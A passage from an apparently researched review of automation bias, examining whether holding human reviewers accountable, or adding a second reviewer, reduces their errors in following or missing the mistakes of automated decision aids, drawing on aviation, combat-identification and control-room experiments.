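It is less clear whether aids that do more of the work cause more errors. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, Sarter and Schroeder gave some pilots an aid that only identified where ice was on the wings or tail, and others an aid that also recommended what to do. Both groups did worse with wrong information than pilots without an aid, and the effect was stronger when the aid recommended an action. In the first Berlin experiment, however, the error rate did not rise when the aid did more. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the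 aid only named the fault, seven when it also listed the necessary actions, and five when it carried them out after approval. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The icing experiment is also hard to explain as a simple failure to check. The pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, which they did not need to open a display or look at a gauge to notice. They may have felt the contrary cues and discounted them, or been too focused on the aid's advice to recognise what the cues meant.

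## Does being held accountable reduce these errors?

Accountability reduced both omission and commission errors in an experiment with students, but it made no significant difference in an experiment with professional pilots. Still, pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors than the others. This correlation is consistent with accountability reducing errors, but it also has other explanations.

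Accountability might reduce these errors by giving people a reason to examine the evidence properly. Many errors come from people who don't look at the contrary evidence, or who look without taking it in, and someone who expects to explain a decision afterwards has a reason to be more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe accountability itself as a pressure to take in more information and combine it in more complex ways. As a definition, this is circular because it assumes that accountability makes people pay more attention. An experiment has to test whether telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions has that effect.

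### The experiment with students

In the main test, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events and sometimes gave wrong directives. They held some students accountable and varied what those students had to answer for. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce errors as much.

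This difference makes sense, because a student who expects to explain poor steering has good reason to keep watching the moving target, which leaves less attention for the gauges. Accountability may therefore direct people's effort towards whatever they expect to be asked about. An organisation that asks its reviewers to explain slow decisions, for example, shouldn't expect them to check more carefully.

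Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, cites the experiment as showing that accountability reduced both commission and omission errors and improved performance. This is a stronger result than a fall in commission errors alone, because students who simply pressed fewer buttons would have made fewer commission errors but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. The most likely explanation is that accountable students looked at the instruments more.

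Accountability also seems to do more than remind people to check. In Skitka's follow-up with 144 students, telling them they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce either kind of error. The students knew they were supposed to check, but they had no particular reason to expect that anyone would ask whether they had. The comparison is only suggestive, because accountability and the instruction to verify were tested in separate experiments.

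However, more checking would not remove all the errors. By the earlier rough estimate, students still followed just over 40% of the wrong directives they had checked. To prevent those errors, accountability would also have to make people look at the instruments more attentively or give them more weight.

Another limitation, according to Wilkins, is that in earlier accountability experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room. The researcher's presence may explain some of the benefit, since people tend to comply with an authority who is present, but reviewers at work often have no supervisor nearby.

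### The experiment with pilots

The same research group addressed the question in a one-page conference paper in 1994, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, by Heers, Marchioro and colleagues. Two papers from 1996 covered both students and pilots. Mosier and colleagues set out to measure how accountability pressures affected each group, but the result they report compares participants by how accountable they felt. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify that it was working correctly and made significantly fewer errors. Burdick and colleagues report the same pattern, also by perceived accountability.

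These two papers may be early reports of the experiments that the group published in full in 1998 and 2000. The authors overlap, the populations are the same and the wording is very similar. Counting the four publications as four separate confirmations would therefore be a mistake.

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gives the full account of the experiment with pilots. The researchers held some of the pilots accountable in the simulated flights that included the false engine fire, but this had no significant effect on performance. The difference in checking and errors appeared only when the researchers later regrouped the pilots by whether they felt accountable.

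Pilots who felt accountable checked more, but the experimenters controlled only which pilots were made accountable. Those who felt accountable may have differed from the others in many ways, any of which could explain the extra checking.

Conscientiousness is an obvious candidate. Suppose that half of all pilots are conscientious. Of these, 80% feel accountable and 80% check a given message. Among the other pilots, both figures are 40%. Suppose also that feeling accountable has no effect whatsoever on checking. The two groups would still look quite different:

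| | Share who are conscientious | Share who check |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who feel accountable | 67% | 67% |
| Pilots who do not feel accountable | 25% | 50% |

An investigator would see a gap of 17 percentage points in checking between pilots who feel accountable and those who don't, even though making more pilots feel accountable would not improve checking. The figures are invented, but any trait that makes people both feel accountable and check more would produce a similar gap.

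The pilots' answers may also have reflected what they had just done. A pilot who remembers comparing several displays has good reason to say that he felt answerable for how he used the automation, and may be more inclined to say so than one who remembers following the messages. In that case, checking would have caused the reported feeling. A false memory of checking could have the same effect, and some pilots did remember fire indicators that had never appeared.

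Finally, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results. If researchers compare people on ten unrelated questionnaire items, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck. Students showed a similar pattern, which makes luck a less likely explanation here. The other two explanations remain possible, since conscientious students could also both feel accountable and check more.

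### Why the pilots may have differed from the students

The researchers' announcement may have had no effect because airline pilots already feel accountable to an employer and a regulator. But if pilots already felt strongly accountable, and that feeling prevents errors, they should have made few errors. Instead, nearly all of them shut down a healthy engine. The researchers were also able to compare pilots who reported feeling accountable with those who did not, so at least some pilots could have felt more accountable than they did.

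The announcement may also have been too weak. A researcher has some authority over a student who is earning course credit, but much less over an experienced captain. Pilots also know that a mistake in a simulator kills nobody, and they may not expect to lose their licence over it. Researchers can test this by checking whether pilots who heard the announcement felt more accountable than those who did not. If both groups felt equally accountable, the experiment did not really test whether feeling accountable reduces errors.

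Even if the announcement made some pilots feel accountable, its effect on errors could be hard to detect. Suppose feeling accountable lowers a pilot's chance of making an error by 20 percentage points, and the announcement raises the share of pilots who feel accountable from 50% to 70%. The announcement would then lower the overall error rate by only 4 points, because it changes how just one pilot in five feels. If each pilot faced a single test event and about half made the error, the researchers would need around 2,400 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

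A simulator experiment could miss even a much larger effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium effect, an experiment needs about 64 people in each of two groups. Experiments with airline crews rarely reach that size, and Degani and Palmer's checklist test had twelve crews. A non-significant result from a small experiment is compatible with no effect, a useful benefit or even some harm.

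Another problem with the false fire warning is that nearly every pilot followed it, so the accountable and non-accountable pilots could hardly have differed, and neither could those who felt accountable and those who did not. A larger sample would not have solved this. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors overall, but the difference must have come mostly from other events in the flight. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that felt accountability protects pilots from this kind of commission error. If anything, it suggests that pilots who felt accountable were about as likely as the others to shut down the engine.

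Skitka's student task was better suited to finding an effect because it gave participants six chances to make each kind of error, which left room for improvement and could reveal small changes. Accountability may affect students and pilots in much the same way, but only the student experiment could detect it. Nobody has tested this by giving students and professionals the same task, announcement and number of chances to make an error.

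### Combat identification

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), Shah and Bliss tested accountability on a task closer to military review. Fifty-two undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task, in which mistakes can mean attacking one's own side or failing to recognise an enemy. They had help from an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

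The difference disappeared, which suggests that accountable students relied less on the aid. They didn't necessarily supervise it better. Suppose a student working alone would misidentify 30% of targets. The table shows how often that student would make an error with each aid.

| What the student does | Errors with the 80% aid | Errors with the 60% aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
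| Follows it half the time, at random | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Ignores it | 30% | 30% | None |
| Follows it when it is right and catches every mistake | 0% | 0% | None |

Ignoring the aid and supervising it perfectly both remove the difference in performance between the two aids. A student who switched from always following the aid to ignoring it would do better with the 60% aid but worse with the 80% aid, and would gain nothing on average. An experiment therefore shows that accountability improves review only if accountable people make fewer errors with the poor aid and no more errors with the good one.

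Chance is also a serious possibility with so few students. If each student worked under only one combination of reliability and accountability, there were about 13 in each group. In groups that small, a difference can easily be significant for non-accountable students but not for accountable ones, even if accountability had little effect.

Both aids were also much less reliable than the one in Skitka's task, which gave correct directives 94% of the time. Students whose aid is wrong in two or four cases out of ten have many chances to learn not to trust it. Accountability might help them act on that knowledge, but do less for people whose aid has been right for months.

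### Sharing resources with an AI agent

In his thesis, Wilkins tested whether accountability changes how people work with an automated partner when no authority figure is present. Each participant played a 16-minute game, running one hospital while a computer agent ran another. Each side had a limited number of doctors, nurses and surgeons and scored a point for every patient it treated. Participants could lend staff to the agent, which tended to reciprocate.

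A training slide told half the participants that an expert would interview them afterwards and ask them to justify their strategies. The other half heard that a hard-drive fault had stopped data collection, and an unplugged drive lay next to the computer to make the story convincing. Wilkins analysed results from 20 people in each group.

| Average | Accountable | Not accountable | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
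| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 | .002 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 | .012 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 | .003 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.8 | .337 |

Accountable participants lent the agent about 50% more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the participants treated fewer. These three significant results are one finding, because lending a nurse raises the agent's score and lowers the participant's. The combined total rose by 1.75 patients, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about two to a gain of about five. Wilkins also found no significant differences in six measures of workload, including mental demand and effort.

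He tested eleven outcomes, which increases the risk of a false positive. A standard correction for eleven tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .0045. The results for lending and for participants' own scores are still significant at that threshold, but the result for the agent's score is not.

The effect is harder to interpret because the comparison group believed that nobody was recording what they did, which is less scrutiny than most people have at work. The experiment therefore compares people who expected an interview with people who felt unobserved, and some of the difference may come from the second group's sense that their performance didn't matter. They were still trying, though, since they treated more patients in their own hospital than the accountable group did.

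Wilkins also tried to measure felt accountability. He had found no existing measure, so he asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. Accountable participants rated themselves slightly lower than the others (5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant. He suggests that the prospect of an interview may have reduced their confidence, or that the others felt safe because no data existed to contradict them. In either case, the question measures confidence more than a sense of having to answer to someone, since a nervous reviewer could feel highly accountable but unprepared.

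*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (Wilkins, León and Chiou) appears to report the same experiment, with 40 participants, half of whom expected to justify their strategy. It adds that the accountable group took longer over their decisions. This is the most relevant result for automation bias, because slower decisions leave more time for checking. But the agent never gave a wrong recommendation, so participants had no errors to catch. The experiment shows that expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine even if no authority figure is present. However, lending the agent more staff is a form of cooperation, and a reviewer who cooperated more with a machine would not necessarily check it more.

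### A null result in hiring and the lack of replications

One experiment compared ways of reducing automation bias among people selecting job applicants. Some received information about errors the system could make, others about their own responsibility for the decision, and the rest only general information. People who learned about system errors checked more thoroughly, but those who learned about their responsibility did not. Across the experiment, people who checked more thoroughly tended to select more suitable applicants.

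This doesn't contradict the 2000 experiment, because people who learned about their responsibility may not have expected to explain their choices to anyone. Still, the result is a reason for organisations not to rely on a notice reminding reviewers that the final decision is theirs.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2000 test by randomly assigning accountability and planting wrong recommendations. Wilkins's 2019 review found only two published studies of accountability in human–automation interaction, one by Skitka and colleagues and one by Shah and Bliss. The review omitted the 1998 pilot experiment, which had a null result among professionals, and so made the evidence look more consistent than it was.

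It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. Wilkins notes that nobody had studied this, and his own sessions took about 45 minutes. Telling people they will have to explain their decisions could have less effect after a few weeks in which no one asks them to, much as people may stop checking a machine that keeps being right.

### How strong the claim is

The strength of the evidence depends on who is reviewing and which error they might make.

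| | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Students, with accountability imposed | Good evidence of a reduction, mainly from one experiment | Good evidence of a reduction, mainly from the same experiment |
| Pilots, with accountability imposed | No significant effect, possibly because the experiment was too small | No significant effect, and almost no room for one on the false fire warning |
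| Pilots who felt accountable | Probably fewer errors, but the cause is unclear | Little sign of protection on the false fire warning |

It is therefore reasonable to claim that accountability reduces automation bias among students in short simulations who must answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The claim is also plausible for professionals, but the only direct test did not support it, though that test was weak. A better experiment would give professionals several wrong recommendations that some of them normally catch, and randomly assign who is held accountable. It would measure how accountable they feel before they start work, so that how much they checked could not affect their answers.

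## When does accountability push reviewers towards the machine instead?

Accountability can push reviewers towards the machine when agreeing with it is the easiest decision to defend. People who expect to be questioned may prepare by examining the evidence, as the accountable students in the flying task seem to have done. They may also just choose the answer their questioner is least likely to criticise. In an organisation that has bought a decision aid and expects people to use it, that answer may be to approve the machine's recommendation.

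### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces biases, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. They concluded that it is most likely to help when:

- people learn that they will have to answer for a decision before they make it;
- they do not know what their audience thinks;
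- the audience judges how they reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Beck (2017) that people also need to respect the audience. He added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

In a murder-trial experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people tended to give too much weight to the evidence they read first, a bias known as the primacy effect. Expecting to justify their views removed this bias, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they read the evidence, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work. Reviewers usually see the machine's recommendation first, so a similar bias would favour the machine. An audit announced after they have formed a view may come too late to correct it.

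Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) studied what happens when people know their audience's views. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, they asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant. Participants wrote down their thoughts either before or after stating a position. The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7, where 1 meant that a person saw only one side of an issue and 3 meant that they clearly recognised at least two.

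| Expected audience | Position (7 = most liberal) | Complexity of thoughts written before stating a position | Complexity of thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 4.68 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The positions in the table come from people who wrote down their thoughts first. These people moved towards the views of a known audience, but thought in more complex ways when the audience was unknown. The increase in complexity was modest, and political opinions have no right answer, so the experiment does not show that anyone made better decisions.

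People who stated a position straight away did not shift significantly towards the audience's views, though the researchers had expected the shift to be almost automatic. This suggests that the others reasoned their way towards those views. A reviewer who knows that a superior wants approvals could likewise come to believe sincerely that the machine is right.

Wilkins objects that people at work often know who will judge them, such as a manager, so the ideal of an unknown audience is hard to achieve. Brown (1999, *Do the Right Thing*) simulated a meeting with staff from advertising agencies and found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information that was acceptable to those they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), writing about intelligence analysts for the US National Academies, point out that an audience may also be known for tolerating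 or punishing dissent.

The last column of the table shows that accountability also made people's thinking more one-sided once they had stated a position. They had known from the start that they would be held accountable, so the cause was their commitment to a position rather than learning about the accountability late. Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers with little job security who answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy. A reviewer who has already approved a recommendation may therefore be slow to admit that new evidence contradicts it.

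### Judging the process can produce conformity

Judging people by results can also make them defend past decisions. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) cite a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw in which people who had to explain how they decided were less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. One explanation is that outcome accountability causes stress, which makes people think more rigidly. Process accountability reassures them that a defensible method will protect them even if the result is bad.

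Outcome accountability can also push reviewers away from the machine. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which people accountable for accuracy became less likely to use a prediction rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. A decision aid is also a kind of prediction rule, so reviewers accountable for results might override it more often. This would help when the aid is wrong and do harm when it is right.

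The laboratory evidence for process accountability has a serious limitation too. In most experiments, participants did not know which methods the evaluator would approve of, so they had to find one that would satisfy almost anyone. But organisations usually tell staff the correct procedure. Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability may then encourage people to conform to that procedure, even if it is defective.

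They do not discuss machines, but the warning also applies to automated recommendations, where the effect of process accountability depends on the procedure. If the procedure says to follow the decision aid unless there is strong evidence against it, approving a recommendation complies with the procedure, but a reviewer who rejects one has to explain why the exception applied. If reviewers must instead compare the recommendation with two independent sources, process accountability gives them a reason to check it.

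The experiments may exaggerate the advantage of process accountability for another reason. Participants in the process groups usually expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. Some of those judged on outcomes received a bonus for good results but never got to explain their decisions. Feeling respected may therefore explain part of the process groups' advantage.

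### The dilution effect

Even when accountability makes people consider more evidence, their decisions can get worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) showed this in *Accountability* with the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information.

In one experiment, 160 undergraduates predicted the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Students who felt they had no useful information were told to predict the university average, about 3.0. Some also read details that at least 80% of people in an earlier test had judged useless for predicting grades, such as that Robert was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Others received more relevant information, such as whether he enjoyed his courses. The students held accountable expected a recorded interview about the information they had used.

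| Information about Robert | Distance of prediction from 3.0, not accountable | Distance of prediction from 3.0, accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Plus irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Plus relevant evidence pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Plus relevant evidence pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The irrelevant details reduced the influence of study hours by about 45% among students who were not accountable and by about 82% among those who were. Accountable students seem to have used everything they read, useful or not. One decided that Robert's cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades. Accountable students were not just predicting an average grade to be safe, because their predictions were more extreme when extra evidence supported an extreme answer. The same pattern appeared when the students judged whether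 a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser.

Cummings cites this paper for the idea that accountability makes people think in more self-critical and complex ways. The paper supports that claim, but its main finding is that more complex thinking made a bias worse. Cummings also cautions that such studies concerned people's judgements of other people and did not involve automation.

The dilution effect itself is now in some doubt. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, did not reproduce it in a preregistered study of 796 participants doing a similar grade-prediction task. Their sample was far larger than the original, which had about 20 students in each cell of the table. The study did not directly test whether accountability magnifies the effect, but it makes the 1989 result less secure.

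If the dilution effect is real, how it changes a reviewer's judgment depends on which evidence is relevant. Suppose one reliable sensor contradicts the machine, and the case file also contains twenty pages of irrelevant background. An accountable reviewer may read all of it and give the sensor too little weight. But if the machine's recommendation is the only good evidence in the file, dilution would make the reviewer trust it too little. Skitka's flying task avoided this problem because students had only a few instruments to check.

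### A reviewer's incentives

Accountability also changes what a reviewer stands to lose. The invented figures below show how much an organisation might blame its reviewers, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves | 0: nobody asks any questions | 2: the reviewer followed the system, as others would have done |
| The reviewer rejects | 8: the reviewer overruled a correct recommendation | 0: the review has worked |

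Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong. The expected blame is 2p for approving and 8(1 − p) for rejecting, so approving is safer for the reviewer whenever p is below 80%. A reviewer who thinks the machine is 70% likely to be wrong expects 1.4 points of blame for approving and 2.4 for rejecting, so they are personally better off approving a recommendation they believe is probably wrong.

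The organisation's interests may be the opposite. If acting on a wrong recommendation does 8 units of harm and blocking a right one does 2, reviewers should reject any recommendation they think has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. When their estimate is between 20% and 80%, approving is safest for them, but rejecting would be better for the organisation. *Over-Accountability* (Stephenson and Gersen, 2023) describes a similar problem in government, where mechanisms meant to make officials serve the public can make them serve it less well.

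The reviewer's position is worse still if nobody finds out that the machine was wrong. When a reviewer blocks an action, the organisation may not learn what would have happened and may assume that the machine was right. The reviewer then loses 8 points for every rejection, so approving is safer even when the reviewer is certain that the machine is wrong.

More accountability does not correct this imbalance. Doubling every figure in the table leaves the threshold at 80%, because the ratio between the two kinds of blame stays the same. More accountability can still encourage checking. If the machine is wrong 6% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything expects 0.12 points of blame per case, which a reliable check would remove. Doubling the blame doubles the benefit of checking, so reviewers have more reason to check if it is quick and easy. But if rejecting brings 8 points of blame even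 when the machine is wrong, they gain nothing from checking because they will approve whatever they find.

The incentives can also favour rejection. If the 2 and the 8 in the table were swapped, reviewers would protect themselves by rejecting any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If wrong approvals did little damage, the organisation would lose many useful recommendations to avoid a few minor errors.

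### Do people expect the machine to protect them?

People may prefer a machine's advice when they have to justify a figure to someone else. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) is about managers, but its participants were 410 online workers who imagined valuing their own house. Some were deciding whether to sell it, while others had to report its value on a loan application that a lender would review.

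Each participant estimated the value, received advice that was always 6% lower, and then gave a final figure. The advice came from either an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some participants learned that 90% of the adviser's past estimates had been accurate. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice, where 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it completely. The approximate figures are calculated from the averages that Aghazadeh and colleagues report, assuming groups of equal size.

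| Adviser | Stated accuracy | Deciding whether to sell | Reporting to a lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | None | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm | 90% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Human | None | About 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Human | 90% | About 0.67 | 0.79 |

When no accuracy rate was stated, people relied much more on the algorithm if they had to report to a lender, but their reliance on the human adviser barely changed. Both advisers gave a lower valuation, so it is less likely that people simply thought a lender would prefer one. They may have expected the lender to see the algorithm as more objective. When an accuracy rate was stated, this pattern disappeared, and people reporting to a lender relied more on the human adviser.

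This result should be treated with caution because the researchers had not predicted it. The two tasks also differed in ways other than accountability, and people reporting to a lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify their use of the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The house had no known correct value, so relying more on the algorithm was not necessarily a mistake.

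A follow-up with 101 people supports the explanation about objectivity. All had to report a value to a lender and could choose either a human or an algorithm as their adviser. When their goal was to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% when it was to be accurate. A gap of this size could be due to chance. On average, participants considered humans more prone to bias and algorithms slightly more prone to error. Some people may therefore choose a machine because it makes them look impartial, even if they doubt it is more accurate.

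However, Aghazadeh and colleagues cite studies in which people penalised algorithms more heavily than humans for mistakes. They also report that people in financial reporting studies generally give less weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from humans, especially when an inspection is likely. In the payoff table, reviewers who expect criticism for trusting a machine would expect more blame for a wrong approval, making rejection safer. Whether accountability pushes reviewers towards the machine therefore depends partly on what they think their audience believes about machines.

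### The moral crumple zone

After a serious accident, the reviewer may get much more blame than the payoff table assumes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely control, and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

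The shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship, in 1988 shows how this could happen. According to Cummings, the investigation found nothing wrong with the ship's software or hardware. If it had stopped there, the crew would have been the obvious people to blame. But it also found that the display was inadequate and overly complex. The controllers thought the airliner was descending when it was climbing. The display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out during combat, in their heads or on scratch pads, from readings taken at different times.

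The prospect of heavy blame may be too remote to make reviewers more willing to reject recommendations in their daily work. Suppose rejecting a correct recommendation always brings 1 point of blame for causing a delay. Approving a wrong one leads to an inquiry once in a thousand times, and the inquiry brings 500 points. The expected blame for a wrong approval is then half a point, so approving is safer unless the reviewer thinks the machine is more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. The reviewer therefore has good reason to keep approving, despite taking most of the blame if a disaster happens.

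A moral crumple zone concerns the blame that other people assign to a reviewer after a failure, whereas felt responsibility is the reviewer's own sense of responsibility beforehand. A reviewer who feels little responsibility may still take all the blame. A reviewer may also feel fully responsible but have ten seconds to decide and no access to the evidence.

Telling reviewers that they will have to explain their decisions may help if they could check the machine's recommendations but don't bother. If they don't have the time or information to do so, telling them this only makes it clearer whom to blame. Those reviewers need more time, better evidence and the authority to reject recommendations.

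## Does a second reviewer or another layer of approval catch the errors?

A second reviewer usually catches fewer errors than one would expect. In a study by Skitka's group, pairs of students were not significantly better than students working alone at resisting wrong directives. Later experiments suggest this is partly because people check less when they share the job. Reviewers who see the same information also tend to make the same mistakes. A second review can still help, especially if each reviewer expects to be judged on their own work.

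### The crew experiment

A second reviewer might catch more errors, because two people have two chances to notice a problem and people can perform better when others are present. Skitka cites a 1920 experiment in which 93% of participants thought of more word associations in company. But people tend to put in less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

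In Skitka's follow-up to the student flying experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

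On average, crews of either size followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives, or 54%, and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error.

Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals, but the size of the experiment indicates which differences it could have detected. If the two students in a pair had caught errors independently, and either could have stopped a wrong response, pairs would have followed about 1.8 wrong directives. An experiment with 48 pairs and 48 individuals would almost certainly have detected that difference, but had only about an even chance of detecting a benefit half as large. The result is therefore strong evidence against the full benefit expected from independent checking, but weak evidence against a modest benefit.

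The design also put the pairs at a disadvantage. A co-pilot who spotted a wrong directive had to speak up before the pilot pressed the button, and the arithmetic left less attention for the instruments. This may be realistic for a cockpit, but the experiment did not test the arrangement used in many approval processes, where the second reviewer makes a separate decision and can stop the action.

### Training, orders and prompts

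The experimenters also varied what they told the crews about checking.

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crews could verify the aid's directives | 3.84 | 64% |
| Crews must verify every directive | 3.31 | 55% |
| Crews must verify every directive, and learned about omission and commission errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Published accounts disagree about which errors the training reduced. The NASA report says it reduced commission errors and had no effect on omission errors, while the researchers' 1998 conference abstract says it reduced omission errors. The abstract is almost certainly wrong, because the NASA report gives the averages behind its claim and the journal version of the experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), agrees with it.

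Training about the errors clearly prevented more of them than the ordinary instructions did, somewhere between 0.3 and 2.2 more out of six, judging by the spread of the scores. Its advantage over the plain order to verify is less certain. Skitka reports that this difference is also significant, but the test statistic in the NASA report (F = 12.80) is more than three times as large as the averages and standard deviations imply. When the test is recalculated from those figures, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 could easily be due to chance.

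It is also unclear whether the training improved the students' checking. Trained crews missed about as many unannounced events as the other crews, so they probably weren't watching the instruments more closely in general. They may have checked the instruments whenever a directive appeared, which would be an improvement. Or they may just have become reluctant to follow the aid. Skitka does not report how often they followed correct directives, so we can't rule this out.

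Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive, but this made no significant difference. The prompt appeared whether the directive was right or wrong, so crews couldn't use it to tell which ones needed attention. The training explained how people go wrong with such aids, but even trained crews followed 43% of the wrong directives. They had heard the explanation just before the task, and its effect might fade over months of work with a reliable machine.

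### Professional crews

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in their two-person crews. However, the study had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it could not show how much the second pilot helped. If crews made errors on about half of the test events, for example, the second pilot might have caught nothing, or might have cut the error rate from a lone pilot's 70% to 49%.

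*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) cites *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, 2001) as finding no obvious benefit from teamwork. The 2001 paper is probably the published account of the Ames study. If so, any comparison with solo pilots relies on earlier experiments, and differences between the pilots or the flights could hide a benefit or create a false one. The study is good evidence that two trained professionals can make these errors together, but it provides little evidence on whether one working alone would make more of them.

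### How often two reviewers make the same mistake

Organisations often add reviewers because they expect each one to catch errors the others miss. If each reviewer approves 10% of wrong recommendations, two should let through only 10% of that 10%, or 1%. This is correct only if the reviewers' errors are unrelated.

Let p be the probability that each reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, and r the correlation between their errors. If either reviewer can stop the action, a wrong recommendation gets through only when both approve it:

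probability that both err = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The p² term is the probability that both reviewers would err if their errors were unrelated. The rest is the extra risk from their tendency to err on the same recommendations. The second reviewer provides the full benefit when r is 0 and none when r is 1, because both reviewers then always make the same mistakes.

| Each reviewer's error rate (p) | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
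|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, the average in the crew experiment | 29% | 34% | 42% | 54% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 5% |

A small correlation between two reviewers' errors matters most when the reviewers are good. If each misses 5% of wrong recommendations, an organisation that assumes their errors are independent expects one wrong recommendation in 400 to get past both. A correlation of 0.2 raises that to about one in 80.

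Errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some wrong recommendations are more convincing than others. Suppose half of them are fairly obvious, and each reviewer approves 20% of those. The other half look plausible, and each reviewer approves 88%. Each reviewer still approves 54% of the wrong recommendations overall, but two reviewers working separately will both approve 41% of them, almost as many as with a correlation of 0.5. A third reviewer with the same approval rates would reduce this only to 34%, compared with 16% if all three made unrelated errors.

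A second reviewer is less likely to catch an error when both reviewers rely on the same screen, because both will miss any evidence against the recommendation that the screen omits. Giving one reviewer a separate source of information may therefore prevent more errors than adding several people who look at the same screen.

Knowing that someone else has already approved a recommendation can also link the two reviewers' errors. Suppose the machine is wrong 6% of the time, and the first reviewer approves 94% of right recommendations and 54% of wrong ones. Only about 3.5% of the recommendations that reach the second reviewer will be wrong, so the second reviewer has good reason to be less suspicious and may check less.

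That inference fails if the first reviewer approves everything, because 6% of the recommendations reaching the second reviewer are then still wrong and the earlier approval is no evidence that a recommendation is correct. Since the machine is usually right, the second reviewer may find it hard to tell a careful colleague from a careless one. The first reviewer may also check less because someone else will review the case later, so each can rely on a check that the other doesn't make.

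### People check less when they share the job

The crew experiment did not record what students looked at, so it could not show whether they were loafing. To find out, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted how often participants checked an automated system's diagnoses. They gave 36 participants, nearly all of them students, three tasks modelled on a chemical plant's control room. In one task, the system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber 144 times over about 48 minutes, and participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on two readings.

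Half the participants believed they alone were responsible for checking. The others met a partner, who sat at a nearby workstation and supposedly shared the job. The experimenters told them that only the team's performance would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's checks, so any change in behaviour came from believing that someone else was also checking.

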